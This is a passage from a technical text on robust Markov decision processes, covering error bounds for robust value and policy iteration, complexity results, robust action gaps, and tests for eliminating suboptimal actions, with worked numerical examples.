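To see why, let x be the largest loss of the greedy policy π in any state, and let T_π be T with the maximum replaced by π's choice. Then V_rob = TV_rob differs from Tv by at most γη. Because π is greedy, Tv = T_π v. The worst-case value of π is the fixed point of T_π and lies within η + x of v, so it differs from T_π v by at most γ(η + x). Adding the two differences gives x ≤ 2γη + γx, which rearranges to the bound.

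With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the bound certifies a loss of at most 1.8. The bound becomes much weaker as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99 and the same initial error of 100, reaching η = 0.1 takes 688 rounds, and the bound is then 19.8. Certifying a loss of at most 1.8 takes 926 rounds.

The true error in v is unknown during the computation because it depends on the robust value, but the size of the last update bounds it. If Tv and v differ by at most η(1 − γ) in every state, then v is within η of the robust value. This follows because the distance from v to V_rob is at most the distance from v to Tv plus γ times the distance from v to V_rob. In the example, the program can stop once an update changes no state's value by more than 0.01, which happens within 70 rounds by a formula from Grand-Clément.

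The certificate is much better if the starting guess is chosen so that the first update lowers no state's value, as happens when rewards are nonnegative and v₀ is zero. Raising the guess never lowers the result of T, so no later update lowers a value either, and the estimates rise towards the robust value from below. The greedy policy π then satisfies T_π v = Tv ≥ v. Applying T_π repeatedly shows that the policy's worst-case value is at least v, so its loss is at most η. After 66 rounds, the certified loss is 0.1 instead of 1.8, with no extra computation. When some rewards are negative, starting every state at the lowest reward divided by 1 − γ has the same effect.

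These bounds assume exact updates. Ho and colleagues note that for many plausible sets the exact result can be irrational, so a program can only approximate it. If each update is off by at most ζ, the errors add up to at most ζ + γζ + γ²ζ + …, or ζ/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.9, an error of at most 0.01 per update adds at most 0.1 to the total error.

### Certifying a given policy

A policy may also come from another source, such as a learning algorithm or a human expert. Two calculations can bound its ε without any knowledge of how it was found. The first is the policy's own worst-case return, R_min(π), which for a rectangular set is the solution of the adversarial MDP. The second is the optimal return in any one model P from the plausible set, which is never below V_rob. The policy is therefore ε-robust optimal with

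ε = max over π′ of R(π′, P) − R_min(π).

The policy that plays Risky with probability 0.2 and Safe otherwise has a worst-case return of 4.72. The optimal return in the model with p = 0.4 is 5, which certifies that the policy is ε-robust optimal with ε = 5 − 4.72 = 0.28. This is exactly how far the policy falls short of the robust optimum. The model with p = 0.6 has an optimal return of 5.4, so it gives only the looser bound ε = 0.68.

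So the quality of the certificate depends on the model. For sets that are rectangular by state-action pair, and for convex sets that are rectangular by state, there is always a model whose optimal return equals the robust value, which generalizes the duality result from the previous section. When the set is rectangular by state-action pair, the transitions that attain the minima in the last round of value iteration are a good candidate for this model. The upper bound is valid for every plausible set, but without rectangularity R_min(π) may be hard to compute.

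Applying T once to the policy's worst-case value function V^π gives another certificate, without a second model. If d is the largest increase in any state, the robust value is at most V^π + d/(1 − γ), so the policy is ε-robust optimal with ε = d/(1 − γ). This bound assumes that an improvement of d could recur at every step, so it can be much larger than the true loss. For the mixture above, d = 0.28 and the bound is 2.8, ten times the true loss, because the decision maker makes the choice only once.

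### Robust policy iteration

Value iteration approaches the robust value without necessarily reaching it. Policy iteration can find an exactly robust optimal policy in a finite number of rounds. For sets that are rectangular by state-action pair, each round has two steps:

1. Evaluate the current deterministic policy exactly, to get its worst-case value V^π(s) in every state.
2. In each state, compute the worst-case value of every action, using V^π for the next states, and switch to the best action if it beats V^π(s).

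When no action improves on the current policy, TV^π = V^π. T has only one fixed point, so V^π is the robust value and ε = 0. In the three-action process, the initial policy chooses Risky, which has a worst-case value of 3.6. Safe is worth 5, so the policy switches to Safe, and no action improves on it in the next round. Pérez's version also discards actions that can no longer be optimal, which the next section covers.

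Pérez evaluates policies by linear programming, which finds the best solution to a set of linear inequalities. The worst-case value function is the largest v that satisfies

v(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′)v(s′) for every state s and every p in U(s, π(s)).

Here the reward depends only on the state and action. There are infinitely many inequalities, one for each p. But suppose each U(s, a) is a polytope, a region with flat sides described by linear inequalities Dp ≤ b. Duality for linear programs then replaces the minimum over p with a maximum over a vector w of nonnegative multipliers, one for each row of D. The inequality holds for every p exactly when some w ≥ 0 satisfies

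v(s) + b·w ≤ r(s, π(s)) and Dᵀw = −γv.

Adding one such w for each state gives an ordinary linear program, whose size is polynomial in the size of the input.

Describing the polytope by inequalities matters because listing its corners would make the linear program too large. Bounds on n probabilities take about 2n inequalities, but the polytope they define can have exponentially many corners.

A single linear program can find the best policy for an ordinary MDP, but this approach doesn't work directly for a robust MDP. Grand-Clément explains that with a fixed policy, the right-hand side is a minimum of linear functions of v, so the solutions form a convex region. Taking the maximum over actions destroys this convexity. Grand-Clément gives a linear program that restores it, but the program has separate variables for each deterministic policy, so its size grows exponentially with the number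 of states.

After t rounds, policy iteration has the same error bound as value iteration, γᵗ times the initial error, but each round requires solving the adversarial MDP, so Grand-Clément expects it to take much more computation. It can still be faster in practice if it stops after few rounds. Pérez used policy iteration to compute bisimulation metrics, which measure how differently two states of an MDP behave, by translating them into a robust MDP. In Pérez's experiments, this was more efficient than the standard method, which repeats a fixed-point update much as value iteration does.

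### How hard the exact problem is

Complexity theory usually replaces an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no question, in this case whether some policy has a worst-case return of at least κ. Pérez shows that this question is in NP for polytopes that are rectangular by state-action pair. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is a deterministic policy, which can be checked with the linear program.

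A "no" answer also has a short proof, although Pérez's theorem doesn't cover it. By duality, if the robust value is below κ, some model in the set has an optimal return below κ. At least one such model consists of a corner from each polytope, so it has a short description, and its optimal return can be checked with an ordinary linear program. The question is therefore in coNP too. Earlier work had established membership in both classes for polytopes given as lists of corners. Problems in both classes are unlikely to be among the hardest in NP, since NP and coNP would then be equal.

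Pérez also shows that the question is at least as hard as solving parity games. In a parity game, two players move a token around a finite graph forever, and each vertex has a number. One player wins if the largest number that comes up infinitely often is even; otherwise the other wins. A known translation turns such a game into one with discounted payments. That game becomes a robust MDP if the decision maker's moves are the actions and the plausible set for each action contains every distribution over the opponent's possible next positions. The worst distribution puts all its probability on the position reached by the opponent's best move.

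A polynomial-time algorithm for these robust MDPs would thus also solve parity games in polynomial time. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017) came close, with an algorithm whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) announced a polynomial-time algorithm, with a running time proportional to n²(n + m) for n vertices and m edges. Later work has not treated the question as settled. Pérez still called it open in April 2026, and the summary of known results in *Lasso Games* (October 2026) places parity games in NP and coNP but does not mention polynomial time.

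OpenAI's results don't close the gap either. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of work by an unreleased OpenAI model as of 7 October, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for parity games and for two broader classes, mean-payoff and stochastic games. The result for stochastic games could matter here, because robust MDPs with polytopes given as lists of corners translate into stochastic games.

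The hardness comes from discount factors close to 1. For any fixed discount factor γ, policy iteration takes polynomial time on polytopes that are rectangular by state-action pair. Asadi and colleagues give a simple argument for why it needs few rounds. In each round, there is a state where the policy's action is furthest from optimal, judged by the robust value. If the policy still used that action there many rounds later, its error would be at least 1 − γ times the earlier error. But the error shrinks by a factor of γ every round, so after log(1 − γ)/log γ rounds, no later policy can use that action in that state.

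With γ = 0.9, this rules out at least one more action every 22 rounds. A problem with 100 states and three actions in each has at most 200 actions to rule out, so policy iteration stops within about 4,400 rounds. Pérez's formula gives a bound of 2.3 million rounds for the same problem. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the plausible sets, as long as they are rectangular by state-action pair.

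Asadi and colleagues prove that, for L∞ sets, policy iteration is strongly polynomial at fixed γ, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends on the number of states and actions but not on how many digits the probabilities and rewards have. Linear programming is not known to be strongly polynomial, so they replace it in the evaluation step with a second policy iteration, in which nature improves its model against the current policy.

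The proof is difficult because nature may have exponentially many corners to choose from. It tracks how much probability nature still has to move between pairs of next states to reach its best model. After a fixed number of rounds, the most important of these amounts has at least halved. The amounts are sums and differences of a limited list of nominal probabilities and radii. With n states, such sums can have only about n log n different orders of magnitude, counted in powers of two, so the halving must end after a polynomial number of rounds. Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, independently found a stronger version of the order-of-magnitude result, which the paper includes.

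A 2021 paper claimed polynomial time for L∞ sets without a proof, saying it followed from work on stochastic games. Asadi and colleagues explain that the claim doesn't follow, because the known translation into a game creates one move for every corner of the uncertainty set. They also explain that an exact solution is useful even though value iteration finds good approximations quickly, because value iteration doesn't easily guarantee an error below a given fraction of the robust value. An error of 0.1 is small if the robust value is 50 but not if it is 0.2.

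### Sets that are rectangular by state

The best policy for a set that is rectangular only by state may have irrational probabilities, so one cannot simply write it down and check it. For convex polytopes, Pérez expresses the question as a statement about real numbers, namely that some action probabilities and values satisfy certain polynomial inequalities for all plausible transitions. Known algorithms decide such statements using polynomial memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP. This bound allows for exponential running time.

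The true complexity may be lower. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a result that places existential–universal sentences about real numbers ("there are … such that for all …") in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE. Pérez's statement has this form, so the result would improve the bound if it covers the same kind of sentence.

These results concern exact answers. Value iteration is enough to find an ε-robust optimal policy, and the practical question is how long each update takes. Ho and colleagues speed up the updates for sets that give each state a budget, written here as κ. Each action's transitions may deviate from their nominal values, as long as the deviations of all the actions in a state add up to at most κ. The Left and Right example has this form, with a budget of 0.2.

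Their method relies on the fact that nature can hold a state's value down to β if it can push every action's value down to β within the budget. For each action, the program finds the smallest deviation that does this, then adds up the deviations and compares the total with the budget, which is 0.2 in the example. Holding the value to 4.5 requires lowering Left's success probability from 0.6 to 0.5 and leaving Right's unchanged, a total deviation of 0.1, which is within the budget. Holding it to 3.6 requires lowering both probabilities to 0.4, a total of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which exceeds the budget. The program then tries the midpoint, 4.05, which requires lowering both to 0.45. The total is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2, exactly the budget, so 4.05 is the robust value. In general, the program keeps halving the interval until it is as narrow as required.

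The method replaces one large optimisation over all the actions with a small one for each action. For A actions and S states, the cost of updating all the states grows as follows, leaving out the logarithmic factors that depend on the required accuracy:

| How the set measures deviations | Cost with the method of Ho and colleagues | Cost with a general interior-point solver |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted 1-norm (sum of absolute changes) | AS² log S | A³S³ |
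| Weighted 2-norm (based on squared changes) | AS³ | A³S³ |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | AS² log A | A³S³ |
| Burg entropy | AS² log A | A³S³ |

Each update for an ordinary MDP with a known model takes on the order of AS² operations. With 10 actions and 100 states, that is 100,000, compared with 1 billion for the general solver and about 460,000 for the new method with the 1-norm. These figures omit constant factors, so they only suggest how running times compare. In experiments, Ho and colleagues solved robust MDPs several orders of magnitude faster than state-of-the-art commercial solvers. The best earlier method for the weighted 1-norm took on the order of AS³ log S operations, so the new one reduces the count by a factor of S.

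## Actions ruled out in the worst case

If a policy's worst-case value is within ε of the robust value in every state, the policy can only rarely take an action that loses much more than ε. To make this precise, we need a measure of how much a single action loses.

### The robust action gap

For a plausible set that is rectangular by state-action pair, the robust value of an action is

Q_rob(s, a) = min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV_rob(s′) ]

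This is the highest return that the decision maker can guarantee after taking a once in s. By the robust Bellman equation, V_rob(s) is the largest of these values. The robust action gap

Δ(s, a) = V_rob(s) − Q_rob(s, a)

is therefore zero for the best actions and positive for all others. An action with a positive gap is robustly suboptimal. In the three-action process, the gaps are 0 for Safe, 1.4 for Risky and 4.1 for Poor.

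If the gap is positive, the action is suboptimal in at least one plausible model. Let P_low be the model that uses, for every state and action, a transition that attains the minimum in Q_rob(s, a). This model is in the set of plausible models because the transitions can vary independently. In P_low, V_rob satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation, so it is the optimal value. Δ(s, a) is therefore the value lost in P_low by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. In the example, P_low has p = 0.4 and q = 0.1.

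Risky is robustly suboptimal, but it is not suboptimal in every plausible model, because it is the best action if p is above 5/9. Which action is robustly suboptimal can also change when the set of plausible models shrinks. If more data narrowed p to between 0.6 and 0.8, Risky's worst-case value would rise to 5.4, and Safe would become robustly suboptimal with a gap of 0.4.

### How often a near-optimal policy can take a bad action

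Suppose a stationary policy π is ε-robust optimal in every state, and let V^π be its worst-case value. Because nature can choose the transition of each action separately, the worst case of a mixture is the average of the worst cases:

V^π(s) = Σ π(s, a) min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over the actions. V^π never exceeds V_rob, so replacing V^π with V_rob on the right can only increase the result. This gives

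V^π(s) ≤ Σ π(s, a) Q_rob(s, a) = V_rob(s) − Σ π(s, a) Δ(s, a).

The left-hand side is at least V_rob(s) − ε, so

Σ π(s, a) Δ(s, a) ≤ ε in every state s.

The average gap of the actions that the policy takes in a state is at most ε. Actions with a gap of at least Δ contribute at least Δ times their total probability to this average, so the policy takes them with probability at most ε/Δ. A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so it never takes an action with a gap above ε.

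For ε = 0.5, this gives the same limits as the earlier comparison of returns, about 0.36 for Risky (0.5/1.4) and 0.12 for Poor (0.5/4.1). Both actions count against the same ε, so a policy that plays Risky 20% of the time uses 0.28 of the 0.5 and can play Poor at most about 5% of the time.

A deterministic ε-optimal policy is exactly robust optimal if ε is below the smallest positive gap in the whole problem, because it can then take only actions with a gap of zero. In the example, every deterministic ε-optimal policy with ε below 1.4 must choose Safe.

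### From small gaps to a small loss

The converse is weaker, because small losses can add up over time. Suppose the average gap of a policy's actions is at most η in every state, and let x be the policy's largest loss, V_rob(s) − V^π(s), in any state. The policy's values for the next states are at most x below the robust values, and γ scales down this difference. Therefore

V^π(s) ≥ Σ π(s, a) Q_rob(s, a) − γx ≥ V_rob(s) − η − γx.

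In the state with the largest loss, this means x ≤ η + γx, so x ≤ η/(1 − γ). The policy is thus η/(1 − γ)-robust optimal in every state.

No smaller bound holds in general. For example, suppose a single state has two actions that both return to it, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.95. At γ = 0.9, the robust value is 10 and the second action has a gap of 0.05, but a policy that always takes it loses 0.05 at every step, for a total discounted loss of 0.5. In the three-action process, the decision maker chooses only once, so an action's gap equals the policy's total loss.

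With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, a policy can therefore use actions with gaps up to 0.05 in any state and any combination. A deterministic policy cannot use any action with a gap above 0.5. Whether it can use an action with a gap between these limits depends on how often it takes the action and how much it loses through other actions. At γ = 0.99, the lower limit falls to 0.005, while the upper limit stays at 0.5.

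### Ruling out actions with an approximate policy

Computing the gap exactly requires the robust value, which the decision maker may not have. The worst-case values of a policy that is ε-robust optimal in every state can be enough to show that a gap is positive. Let

Q^π(s, a) = min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′) ]

be the one-step worst-case value of an action, computed with the policy's own values for the next states. If

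Q^π(s, a) < V^π(s) − γε

then a is robustly suboptimal in s. To see this, note that the robust value is at most ε above V^π in every state, so Q_rob(s, a) is at most γε above Q^π(s, a). This puts it below V^π(s), which is itself at most V_rob(s).

A policy that plays Risky 30% of the time and Safe otherwise has a worst-case value of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3.6 = 4.58, so ε = 0.42. The threshold is 4.58 − 0.9 × 0.42, or about 4.20. Risky's value of 3.6 and Poor's of 0.9 are both below it, so both actions are robustly suboptimal, even though the policy used to compute the threshold sometimes plays Risky.

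The threshold can be raised without extra computation. The best one-step value, (TV^π)(s), is at least V^π(s) and at most V_rob(s), so it can replace V^π(s) in the test. In the example, (TV^π)(s) is 5, the value of Safe, which raises the threshold to about 4.62.

The same quantities bound the size of the gap:

(TV^π)(s) − γε − Q^π(s, a) ≤ Δ(s, a) ≤ V^π(s) + ε − Q^π(s, a)

For Risky, the lower bound on the gap is about 1.02, and the upper bound is 1.4, which equals the true gap. The lower bound matters when the decision maker will accept a near-optimal policy, because a positive gap excludes an action only from policies that are robust optimal in every state. To exclude an action from every deterministic policy that is 0.5-robust optimal in every state, the gap must be above 0.5, and the lower bound shows that Risky's gap is large enough.

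### The span test

The test above requires a policy's exact worst-case values and a bound on its loss. Pérez gives a test that works with any guess x at the robust value, however poor. Let Q_x(s, a) be the one-step worst-case value of an action when x supplies the values of the next states, so that (Tx)(s) is the largest Q_x(s, a) in the state. The span of the update is its largest change in any state minus its smallest:

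span(Tx − x) = max over s of (Tx − x)(s) − min over s of (Tx − x)(s)

Action a is robustly suboptimal in state s if

Q_x(s, a) < (Tx)(s) − γ/(1 − γ) × span(Tx − x).

The proof first brackets the robust value. Let b be the smallest change divided by 1 − γ, and c the largest change divided by 1 − γ. Adding a constant k to the guess in every state adds γk to the result of T, because probabilities sum to 1. Applying T to x + b therefore gives

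T(x + b) = Tx + γb ≥ x + (1 − γ)b + γb = x + b.

So the update does not lower any state's value. Further updates raise the values towards V_rob, as in value iteration from a low starting guess, so x + b ≤ V_rob. The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives V_rob ≤ x + c.

The rest follows from a chain of inequalities:

Q_rob(s, a) ≤ Q_x(s, a) + γc < (Tx)(s) + γb = (T(x + b))(s) ≤ V_rob(s)

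The first step uses the upper bound on V_rob and the last uses the lower bound. The strict inequality in the middle is the test's condition, because γ(c − b) equals γ/(1 − γ) times the span. Pérez's proof uses the same b and c but doesn't show that the robust value lies between the bounds they give. *A Modified Dynamic Programming Method for Markovian Decision Problems* (MacQueen, 1965) had proved the corresponding bounds for known models. The argument carries over because raising a guess or adding a constant to it has the same effect under the robust operator as under the ordinary one.

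Suppose x = V^π, where π is the policy that plays Risky 30% of the time. One update raises the start state's value by 0.42 and changes no other value, so the span is 0.42. At γ = 0.9, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9, so the threshold is 5 − 9 × 0.42 = 1.22. The span test therefore rules out Poor but not Risky.

| Test applied to the policy that plays Risky 30% of the time | Threshold | Actions ruled out |
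|---|---|---|
| Policy's value minus γε, with ε = 0.42 | 4.20 | Risky, Poor |
| Best one-step value minus γε, with ε = 0.42 | 4.62 | Risky, Poor |
| Span test, without knowing ε | 1.22 | Poor |

The span test does worse here because it allows for an improvement of 0.42 recurring at every step. It does much better when an update raises all the values by similar amounts. In the one-state example with payments of 1 and 0.95, the first update from a guess of zero gives 1, far from the robust value of 10. But with only one state, the span is zero, so b and c both equal 10 and the test rules out the second action at once. Ordinary value iteration would need 66 rounds to get within 0.01 of 10.

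The test doesn't require x to be accurate, but it assumes exact updates. If a program computes each Q_x(s, a) only to within ζ, it should lower the threshold by 2ζ/(1 − γ) to allow for errors in the two values being compared and in the span. With ζ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the correction is 0.2.

### The test's history for known models

MacQueen developed the bounds to speed up value iteration, and tested them on a problem about when to replace a car, from Ronald Howard's 1960 textbook. After 25 rounds, the upper and lower bounds were within 1.3% of the optimal value, and the method had found the optimal policy. The standard method's estimate was 40.5% too low at that point, and 1.1% too low after 160 rounds. Both methods do essentially the same computations in each round.

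In *A Test for Suboptimal Actions in Markovian Decision Problems* (1967), MacQueen used the bounds to discard actions. The program can permanently drop an action if an upper bound on its value is below a lower bound on the state's optimal value. On Howard's problem, this reduced the computation by at least 75%. In *Elimination of Suboptimal Actions in Markov Decision Problems* (1973), Grinold pointed out that policy iteration and linear programming also yield suitable bounds with little effort.

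MacQueen's version needs a second pass over the actions because it compares each one with the result of the current update, which the program has only after evaluating them all. In *A Unified Approach to Algorithms with a Suboptimality Test*, Ohno (1981) estimated that this extra pass takes about as much work as the update itself. Ohno therefore preferred the kind of test that Hastings and Mello (1973) proposed in *Tests for Suboptimal Actions in Discounted Markov Programming*. It uses bounds from the previous round, so the program can discard an action as soon as it has computed that action's value.

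Knowing the threshold in advance is even more useful in a robust MDP, where evaluating an action involves searching for its worst transition. Any transition in U(s, a) gives an upper bound on the action's worst-case value. Once the search finds a transition whose bound is below the threshold, the program can discard the action without finding the worst one.

A crude version of the test needs no previous rounds. With x = 0, Q_x(s, a) is the action's worst-case expected reward for one step. The span is then the difference between the highest and lowest of the states' best one-step rewards. *Identification of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Sladký, 2010) gives this rule for known models, with costs instead of rewards. If the best one-step rewards range from 4 to 5 across the states and γ = 0.9, the rule discards any action whose one-step reward is more than 9 below the best in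 its state. At γ = 0.5, it discards any action more than 1 below the best.

Sladký also proves that, with finitely many actions and a single optimal policy, repeated testing removes every other action after finitely many rounds. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions*, note that value iteration can identify an optimal policy, rather than an ε-optimal one, only by eliminating actions. They also eliminate actions using samples from an unknown model, with a small probability of error.

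### Pruning during policy iteration

Pérez adds the span test to robust policy iteration. Each round already computes the worst-case value of the current policy, V^π(s), and the one-step value of each action, Q^π(s, a). Subtracting V^π(s) from Q^π(s, a) gives the action's advantage over the current policy. The largest advantage in a state is the change that an update would make to that state's value, so the span is the highest of these maxima across the states minus the lowest. The test then removes every action whose advantage is below the largest in its state by more than γ/(1 − γ) times the span.

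Removing these actions doesn't change the robust value, so the smaller problem has the same solution. Whether an action is robustly suboptimal doesn't depend on the current policy, so removed actions never need to be reconsidered. If only one action remains in every state, the policy that takes those actions is robust optimal. If two actions tie for best in a state, the test never removes either.

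In the three-action process, policy iteration finishes in two rounds, before pruning can help. When it starts from Risky, the advantages in the start state are 1.4 for Safe, 0 for Risky and −2.7 for Poor, and the largest advantage in every other state is zero. The span is therefore 1.4, and the program keeps every action because all of them are within 12.6 of the best.

In larger problems, how soon an action disappears depends on its gap. If the policy's values are within e of the robust value in every state, the span is at most e, and the best one-step value in a state is at most γe below V_rob(s). The test therefore removes any action whose gap exceeds

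γe + γe/(1 − γ) = eγ(2 − γ)/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 this is 9.9e, so an action with a gap of 1 is ruled out by the time the error falls below about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the error has to be about ten times smaller. Actions with large gaps can be ruled out early, while those nearly tied with the best action remain until the values are almost exact.

Pérez measured the effect of pruning on robust MDPs built from Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which an agent crosses an icy grid without falling into holes. The discount factor was 0.9, and policy iteration ran from ten random initial policies, both with and without pruning. Pruning reduced the average time from 15.2 to 12.1 seconds with 625 states, and from 392 to 314 seconds with 10,000 states. Both savings are about 20%, mostly because the algorithm finished about one round earlier. They are much smaller than MacQueen's 75% because policy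 iteration needed at most eight rounds even without pruning. On a problem with 160,000 states, both versions ran out of memory while evaluating the first policy, before any pruning.

### Guarantees from the start state only

The limits on a policy's actions assumed that the policy is ε-robust optimal in every state. A guarantee from the start state alone is weaker, and the model P_low makes it possible to say by how much. In P_low, taking action a in state s leads to an expected reward plus discounted robust value of V_rob(s) − Δ(s, a). Adding up these differences along a run, with each step discounted, gives

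V_rob − R(π, P_low) = E[ Δ(s₀, a₀) + γΔ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Δ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E averages over runs of π in P_low. The policy earns at least V_rob − ε in every plausible model, including this one, so the expected discounted sum of its gaps is at most ε. This holds for every ε-robust optimal policy, even one that depends on the history.

Let d be the expected number of visits to a state in P_low, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. The average gap of the actions the policy takes in that state can then be as high as ε/d. If the policy never reaches the state in P_low, d is zero and the guarantee doesn't limit its actions there.

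In the earlier variant where the process reaches the three-action choice after one step with probability 0.1, d is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Take ε = 0.15, a third of the robust value of 0.45. If the guarantee held in every state, the policy could play Risky at most 11% of the time. If the guarantee holds only from the start, the average gap at the choice can be as high as 0.15/0.09, or about 1.67, so the policy can play Risky every time.

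A state that is rarely reached in the worst case may be reached often under the true model. Suppose the probability of reaching the choice could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Reaching the choice is worth more than ending the process, so the worst-case model P_low sets this probability to 0.1, and always playing Risky still qualifies as near-optimal. If the true probability is 0.9, the policy will face the choice in most runs and take a robustly suboptimal action each time.

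Grand-Clément compares policies that are optimal from every state to subgame-perfect equilibria in game theory, where players must choose well even in parts of the game that play never reaches. An analyst needs this stronger guarantee to draw conclusions about actions in every state. Robust value iteration and policy iteration provide it because their error bounds hold in every state.

### Actions that share an uncertain parameter

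The limits on individual actions also depend on the uncertainty being independent between actions. Suppose the decision maker wins 1 for correctly guessing which side of a hidden coin is up. The plausible set contains two models, one for each side. Neither guess alone guarantees anything, because the coin could show the other side. Guessing at random with equal probability wins half the time in both models, so it guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2, which is the robust value.

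Judged separately, each guess has a worst-case value of 0 and seems to lose 1/2, yet the robust optimal policy mixes only these two guesses. The average gap of its actions is therefore 1/2, although its ε is 0. The earlier proof fails here because the worst case of the mixture is not the average of the two worst cases. Each guess does worst when the coin shows the opposite side, and no single model is the worst case for both.

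Enlarging the plausible set until it is rectangular by state-action pair keeps guarantees about returns valid, because the larger set still contains the true model, but it can rule out actions that the best policy needs. Suppose the guessing example has a third option, Pass, which always gives a reward of 0.4. In the enlarged set, both guesses can fail at once, so Pass is the only robust optimal action and each guess has a gap of 0.4. In the original set, guessing at random guarantees 0.5, so a robust optimal policy never passes. The earlier example with Left and Right has the same problem. In the enlarged set, Right has a gap of 0.9, but the robust optimal policy for the original set plays it half the time.

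When the uncertainty is linked within each state, a valid test must compare actions within the same model. *A suboptimality test for two person zero sum Markov games* (Reetz and van der Wal, 1976) describes such a test for two-player games. The test eliminates an action if some mixture of actions does better against everything the opponent can do. In a robust MDP, the opponent's options are the plausible transitions in the state. Here the random guess earns 0.5 whichever side is up, while Pass earns 0.4, so the test eliminates Pass. It keeps both guesses because each earns 1 in one of the models. If the process continues after the choice and the later values lie between b and c, as before, the mixture must be better by more than γ(c − b) in every case.

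This test can fail to rule out actions that no robust optimal policy uses. If Pass earned 0.6, the only robust optimal policy would be to pass every time. But the test would still keep Heads, because Heads earns 1 when the coin shows heads, so no mixture does better than Heads in both models.

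## Actions that are suboptimal in every plausible model

A robustly suboptimal action can still be the best one in the true model, as Risky is whenever p exceeds 5/9. Poor, by contrast, is suboptimal whichever model is true, because it is never worth more than 2.7 and Safe is always worth 5.

### Two senses of "suboptimal"

For a model P, let V_P(s) be the optimal value of state s in that model, and Q_P(s, a) the value of taking action a once and then acting optimally for P. An action is suboptimal in every plausible model if

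Q_P(s, a) < V_P(s) for every P in U.

| Action | Action value | Robust action gap | Models in which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 0 | p up to 5/9 |
| Risky | 3.6 to 7.2 | 1.4 | p from 5/9 |
| Poor | 0.9 to 2.7 | 4.1 | None |

When the set of plausible models is rectangular by state-action pair, an action that is suboptimal in every plausible model is also robustly suboptimal. This is because the set contains the worst-case model P_low, and an action's loss in P_low is its robust action gap. For other sets the implication can fail, as the guessing game at the end of this section shows.

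New data also affects the two claims differently. If the plausible set shrinks, an action that was suboptimal in every model remains so, because the smaller set contains no new models. But a robustly suboptimal action can become the best one, as Risky does when data narrows p to between 0.6 and 0.8.

An action can be suboptimal in every plausible model even if no single alternative is better in all of them, since one alternative may be better in some models and another in the rest.

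### The optimistic-value test

Checking the definition directly would mean solving every model in the set. A simpler test compares two numbers. The first is the action's optimistic value,

Q_best(s, a) = max over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV_best(s′) ]

where V_best(s) is the largest Q_best(s, a) in the state. This is the robust Bellman equation with nature helping the decision maker at every step. Buffet and Aberdeen (2004), in *Planning with Robust (L)RTDP*, point out that the optimistic problem is an ordinary decision problem in which each decision consists of an action and a local model. Value iteration therefore solves it, using the sorting procedure in reverse for interval sets.

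The second number is the worst-case value V^π(s) of any policy π. If

Q_best(s, a) < V^π(s)

then a is suboptimal in every plausible model, because for each P in the set

Q_P(s, a) ≤ Q_best(s, a) < V^π(s) ≤ V_P(s).

The first inequality holds because the action's value in any plausible model is at most its optimistic value. The last holds because the value of π in P is at least V^π(s), and the best policy for P has at least as high a value as π.

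Poor has an optimistic value of 2.7, and always choosing Safe has a worst-case value of 5, so the test rules out Poor, which loses at least 2.3 in every model. A worse policy can also rule out Poor. Always choosing Risky guarantees only 3.6, but that is still more than 2.7. No policy can rule out Risky, because its optimistic value of 7.2 is above the robust value.

The test can rule out more actions with a better policy. If π is ε-robust optimal in every state, V^π(s) is at least V_rob(s) − ε, so the test rules out every action whose optimistic value is more than ε below the robust value. Suppose the process had a fourth action worth between 4 and 4.8. The policy that plays Risky 30% of the time has a worst-case value of 4.58, so its ε is 0.42. With this policy, the test easily rules out Poor but misses the fourth action. For sets that are rectangular by state-action pair, one robust Bellman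 update of the policy's values reduces the largest possible shortfall from ε to γε. Here the update gives 5, which rules out the fourth action too.

A larger ε makes the test miss more suboptimal actions but never makes it rule out an action wrongly. The test compares a true upper bound with a true lower bound, so it doesn't need the safety margin that tests based on approximate values need. For a single known model, *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a test with such a margin, for values that may be wrong by up to ε in either direction. It rules out an action only if the action's estimated value is more than (1 + γ)ε below the state's estimated value. The margin covers an error of up to ε in the state's own value and up to γε from errors in the next states' values.

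The optimistic values can also be approximate, as long as they are never too low. If value iteration starts from the largest reward divided by 1 − γ in every state, its estimates fall towards V_best from above, so the program can stop after any round and use the current estimates. If these overstate an action's optimistic value by at most η, the test still finds the action when its true optimistic value is more than ε + η below the robust value.

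In a known model, the upper and lower bounds on a value converge to the same number with enough computation, so repeated testing can eventually remove every suboptimal action. With a set of plausible models, the bounds usually converge to different numbers, V_best and V_rob. More computation cannot close that gap, and only a smaller set narrows it.

Reinforcement learning uses the same comparison with bounds estimated from data. The algorithm in *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (2021) drops an action when the upper bound on its value is below the lower bound on the state's optimal value. If the bounds hold, it never drops an optimal action. Similarly, if a plausible set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, then with at least that probability every action the test rules out is suboptimal in the true model. We don't need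 to divide δ among the actions, because all these conclusions are correct whenever the set contains the true model.

### Bounded-parameter MDPs

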